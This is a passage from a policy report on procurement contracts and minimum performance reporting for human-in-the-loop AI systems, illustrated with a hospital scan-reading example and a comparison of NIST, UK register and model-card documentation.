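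The hospital could also charge the supplier for additional deferrals. A five-minute reading costs the hospital €8.33, and at that price the 2,000 extra deferrals would cost the supplier more than they saved it. But a supplier that cared only about money would then defer a scan only if the AI's chance of being wrong was above 8.33%. That threshold is far too high for a possible tumour, because missing one does much more than €100 of harm.

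A simpler arrangement is for the hospital to control the threshold, as the sample clause provides, and judge the supplier's performance at a fixed coverage. Deductions can then apply to things the supplier fully controls, such as late reports, missing records and updates released without a test. The deduction for failing to report should be larger than the one for reporting a bad result, or the supplier would be better off not reporting. OMB gives related advice in M-25-22, telling agencies to check that any performance incentive uses metrics tied to the results they want.

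For serious failures, the hospital needs the right to suspend the AI, return to the previous version or end the contract. It also needs enough trained staff to work without the AI, because the right to suspend is of little use if nobody can read the 8,000 scans the AI would have handled. Ending a contract can also be expensive. If an agency terminates an order for cause, GSA's clause caps what the contractor owes towards decommissioning costs at 25% of the order's value, so the agency could recover at most $100,000 on a $400,000 order. A cap makes it easier for small suppliers to bid, but a buyer that accepts one should budget for any costs above it.

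US federal agencies have a further remedy if a supplier gives false information. M-26-04 directs them to identify which of its transparency requirements are material to payment, and Crowell & Moring warn that failing to meet those requirements could lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Other buyers can get a weaker remedy by making the figures in the bid a contractual warranty. If the hospital's supplier reported 50 misses and an audit of the same test found 90, the hospital could end the contract because the figure was false, without having to prove that any patient was harmed.

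## What would a minimum report contain?

No regulator or standards body appears to have adopted or proposed a complete reporting standard for human-in-the-loop systems. The closest is a planned US standard on testing people and AI together, which HFES, a professional society for human factors research, announced in *Proposed Standard* (2025). It would cover their joint performance and whether people notice and respond properly when the AI is wrong. But it would be guidance on running tests, not a list of results to disclose, and it leaves out testing the AI alone, which a buyer needs for comparison.

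Related projects are more general or less advanced. NIST, the US standards agency, is drafting a framework for testing AI that won't focus on specific methods. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 25880* (2026), the international bodies ISO and IEC did not register a project on how organisations should combine people and AI until June 2026. The fields proposed below are therefore assembled from the experiments and partial rules described so far, and no authority has endorsed them as a set.

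### Four tests for a field

A field belongs in a minimum report if it passes four tests:

- It could change a decision to buy the system, keep using it or stop.
- The provider or deployer can measure it at reasonable cost.
- Nobody can easily improve it without improving the system.
- It has one definition, so two organisations with the same results would report the same figure.

The override rate does not qualify for a minimum report because it is easy to raise without catching more mistakes, nor does the "hallucination rate", because it has too many definitions. Selective error qualifies only if it is reported with coverage, so the two belong in one field. The AUROC measures ranking well but is unnecessary if the report includes a risk-coverage curve.

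Reading 100 planted errors at five minutes each takes only about eight hours, plus the time to prepare them.

A long form may also go unfinished. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined 8,368 records of government AI covering 72 countries. The US inventory had the most fields, 21 of a possible 23, but on average each field was filled in for only 55% of the records. Argentina's five fields and Singapore's eight were all complete. The US inventory was also much larger than most, so this doesn't prove that length causes gaps, but it is a reason to keep the list short and to require "not measured" instead of a blank.

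### The hospital's report, filled in

Suppose that in August 2026 the hospital ran the AI on the 10,000 scans it took in July 2024. Staff had read them all at the time, and two years of follow-up had shown which patients were ill, so the staff-only baseline cost almost nothing. Staff who hadn't seen the scans before then read the 2,000 that the AI deferred. The hospital began using the AI in September and completed this report at the end of November. (The dates, confidence scores, waiting time and new scanner are additions to the earlier example.)

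| Field | The hospital's entry | Due from | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and arrangement | Reads adults' scans for one disease. The AI's answer stands unless it defers, and staff read deferred scans from scratch. | Provider (use), deployer (arrangement) | All |
| Test data and dates | 10,000 of the hospital's scans from July 2024, 1,000 of them diseased. Follow-up to July 2026. Software version 4.2. | Both | All |
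| Calibration by class | "Healthy" answers: 99% average confidence, 99.3% right (7,350 of 7,400). "Diseased" answers: 94% average confidence, 75% right (450 of 600). | Provider | Buyer, regulator |
| Threshold and risk-coverage curve | Threshold of 90% confidence, set by the hospital. Selective error: 7% at 100% coverage, 2.5% at 80%, 1.2% at 60%. | Provider (curve), deployer (threshold) | Buyer, regulator. Public: coverage and error in use |
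| Deferral rate overall and by group | November: 20% overall, 50% for minority patients (500 of 1,000), 17% for others (1,500 of 9,000). Reading took 167 of 200 available hours. Nine in ten deferred scans read within three days. | Deployer | All |
| Misses and false alarms, with 95% intervals | AI on answered scans: 50 of 500 missed, 10% (7.7–12.9%); 150 of 7,500 false alarms, 2% (1.7–2.3%). Minority patients: 5 of 50 missed, 10% (4.3–21.4%). Staff on deferred scans: 150 of 500 missed, 30% (26.1–34.2%); 150 of 1,500 false alarms, 10% (8.6–11.6%). | Provider (AI), deployer (staff) | All |
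| Combined error against both baselines | AI and staff: 5% (200 misses, 300 false alarms). Staff alone: 6% (225 and 375). AI alone: 7% (250 and 450). | Deployer, with the AI's withheld answers from the provider | All |
| Share of planted errors caught | 20 of 100 (13–29%), in an October trial where staff glanced at the AI's answers. | Deployer | All |
| Changes since the last test | Software: none. New scanner since 16 November, about 1,500 scans a month, not yet tested. | Both | All |

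The AI is overconfident when it answers "diseased". A doctor who sees 94% confidence beside that answer would expect about one such answer in 17 to be wrong, but one in four is. This isn't visible in the overall figures, where average confidence across all answered scans is 98.6% and accuracy is 97.5%. The hospital shouldn't show doctors the confidence number until the provider has corrected it.

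The planted errors show that a glance catches little, so the hospital uses its spare hours for random checks instead. The new scanner needs a test soon because it produces 15% of the hospital's scans.

The hospital can't yet be confident from the combined error that the AI reduces misses. Misses fell only from 225 to 200, and the intervals for the two miss rates overlap (20.0–25.2% and 17.6–22.6%). The staff baseline may also slightly undercount misses, because patients whom staff cleared in 2024 probably had fewer later tests that could have revealed one.

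Most of the fields have a precedent. US rules for cancer-detection software cover the combined result and both baselines. The TRIPOD+AI guideline includes calibration, and Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends planted errors. NIST's *Measure* guidance, which accompanies its AI Risk Management Framework, covers misses, false alarms, intervals and decision thresholds. The risk-coverage curve and the deferral rate by group come from research, and none of the rules described so far explicitly requires either.

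Before a sale, the provider can complete only its own entries, using its own test data.

### What a low-risk user could omit

The full report would be excessive for most office software. Buyers and regulators should require more of it when errors would be more serious or harder to reverse, and when the system affects more people.

| Tier | When it applies | What to report | When to repeat the tests |
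|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Errors are easy to see and undo, and affect few people | Use and arrangement, errors in a random sample, changes | After a major update |
| Middle | Errors cost people money or time, or small errors affect many people | Also test data, coverage with selective error, deferral rate, misses and false alarms | Every year and after a major update |
| High | Errors can cause serious or lasting harm | All nine fields | Before use and after every significant change |

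Suppose a small office uses AI to sort 200 emails a week, and colleagues forward any that reach the wrong person. Someone checks 100 emails in under an hour and finds four mistakes, which suggests an error rate between about 2% and 10%. That is enough to decide whether to keep the tool. The office can omit calibration, the risk-coverage curve, group results, baselines and planted errors, because colleagues see the mistakes and can easily correct them. Existing sign-offs can serve as the record of human review, as Oregon allows for many uses.

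At a tax authority that sorts two million letters a year, a 2% error rate would misdirect 40,000 of them. Each mistake might be minor, but the number of people affected justifies the middle tier.

The tier has to depend on how the software is used. Under *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), guidance for the UK government's public register of algorithmic tools, software that turns handwriting into text for an archive would probably fall outside the register. The same software might belong there if it read application forms for a public service, because applicants with some styles of handwriting could be less likely to succeed.

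Deployers have an incentive to put themselves in the low tier. To counter this, a regulator could treat every use on the EU AI Act's high-risk lists as high-tier unless the deployer publishes a reason for an exception. A small clinic shouldn't get a lower tier just because testing is expensive, since a missed tumour is as serious there as in a large hospital. It could pool its tests with other clinics.

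### What the public should see

Buyers and regulators need every field in the report, and regulators also need access to the underlying records. The public version can be shorter. In the NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect public documents to contain less than those for customers or regulators, particularly where trade secrets or personal data are involved.

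There are few good reasons to withhold error counts, but some details need protection. If a benefits agency published the exact score that triggers a fraud check, claimants could try to stay just below it. Reviewers shouldn't see in advance which errors were planted to test them, and a count for a very small group might identify a patient. For an AI system that reads scans, the public loses little if the hospital withholds the full curve of error against coverage, as long as it publishes both figures at the setting it uses.

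*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) divides the UK register's material into a plain summary for the general public and a more detailed part for journalists, researchers and other specialists. Both are public by default, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). Publishing both seems better than hiding the detail, because patients can read the summary and researchers can check the figures behind it. The hospital's summary could read: "Of 1,000 patients with the disease, the AI and our staff together missed 200. Our staff alone missed 225, a difference that may be due to chance."

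A published summary is useful only if people can find it. Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative. The hospital could make its summary easier to find by including a link in the letter that gives patients their results.

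How governments judge whether such reports work also matters. GDS's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 UK government evaluation of how well register records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is a good aim, but an honest report on a bad system should reduce trust in it. A better test would be to give people reports on a good system and a bad one and see whether they can tell which is which.

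### What existing documents already hold

The template by Amironesei and Dunietz is a detailed recent version of a model card, so it gives a fair idea of what a buyer can learn from such documents. The table compares it with NIST's guidance on measuring performance and oversight, and with the UK register.

| Field | Model template by Amironesei and Dunietz | Measurement guidance from NIST | UK register |
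|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and arrangement | Use only | Degree of human oversight | Both |
| Test data and dates | Recommended | Test sets and conditions | Data used to develop the model |
| Calibration by class | No specific field | No specific item | No specific field |
| Threshold and risk-coverage curve | Neither | Threshold only | Neither |
| Deferral rate | No | No specific item | Number of decisions only |
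| Misses and false alarms | Provider chooses the metrics; intervals optional | Both rates, intervals and results by group | Public body chooses the metrics |
| Combined error and baselines | No | No specific comparison of all three | Describes the previous process, with no required error rate |
| Planted errors caught | No | Override statistics and operators' competence | No |
| Changes | Optional log | Monitoring in use | Model version and maintenance |

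The largest gap is in the model template, which deliberately leaves out the rest of the system. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes anything that processes the output afterwards, such as a threshold. They leave whole systems to future work because documentation practices for them are less mature. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center objected that many of the most significant risks come from how the parts of a system interact.

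The hospital example supports that objection, since the combined error depends partly on the staff who read the deferred scans. The template also only recommends including evaluation results, so a document could conform to it without reporting any error rates.

NIST's measurement guidance comes closest to a minimum report in its coverage of the AI's own errors. For human oversight, its suggestions include statistics on overrides, complaints and response times (Measure 2.8 in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*). A deployer could collect all of these without learning how many mistakes its reviewers miss. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the guidance afterwards, which would be a good opportunity to add the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

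The UK register is the strongest of the three on how people and software work together. Its guidance includes an invented example in which a council uses software to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Staff check the results, and the council counts overrides and successful appeals. But if 100 children received the wrong place and their parents never noticed, neither count would include those mistakes. The council could recheck 300 allocations chosen at random and expect to find about ten of them.

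Preparing a record takes about three to five hours once a team has the information, so a few more counts would add little writing. Most of the extra work would be running the tests.

Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, a minister's answer to Parliament, explains that publishing records in the register is mandatory under government policy, not by law, and that teams must commit to publishing a record before they receive funds for a tool the policy covers. But the government's guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), says that teams who answer "no" when asked to commit won't automatically be rejected, though they must explain why. A department could therefore get money for a tool without committing to publish a record.

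### One standard or one for each sector?

A single standard would help small buyers compare products and let suppliers reuse the same figures for many customers. The UK register uses one template for every algorithmic tool, while *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* describes China's template as algorithm-specific.

The case for sector standards is that different kinds of AI system make different errors. A scan reader can miss a disease, while an AI scribe can omit a symptom or invent one. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announces a draft framework, says that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between fields. The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).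 That could produce more relevant tests, but buyers couldn't easily compare the results, and a provider could design a test that its product was likely to pass.

A metric isn't useful just because every report uses it. GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* lists a readability score among the common metrics for generative AI. A chatbot that wrongly told people they couldn't claim a benefit would still score well if its sentences were short and simple.

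Das and Guha recommend a shared core with additional modules. This is the best compromise, but their core includes only basics such as the system's identity, the organisation responsible and the date of the last update. They put human involvement and evaluation in modules, so a report limited to the core would leave out almost everything a buyer needs to judge the system. A better core would contain the nine fields and their definitions. Each sector would then decide what counts as an error, how to grade its severity, how long to wait for outcomes, and what result is good enough.

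| Core term | Scan reader | AI scribe | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | One scan | One note, with errors also counted per statement | One task, with errors also counted per step |
| Deferral | The AI withholds its reading | The scribe leaves a passage for the doctor to complete | The agent asks a person to decide |
| Error types | Misses and false alarms | Omissions and fabrications | Harmful actions taken and useful actions wrongly refused |

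Amironesei and Dunietz have a sensible rule for such additions. Anyone can write a "profile" of their template for a sector or level of risk. A profile may add fields or make optional ones mandatory, but it can't contradict the basic template. The same rule would stop an industry from dropping the combined error because its members found it embarrassing. It would also protect buyers of products that no specialist regulator covers. Those products might never get a sector module, so the core has to include the comparison with staff alone and the AI alone.
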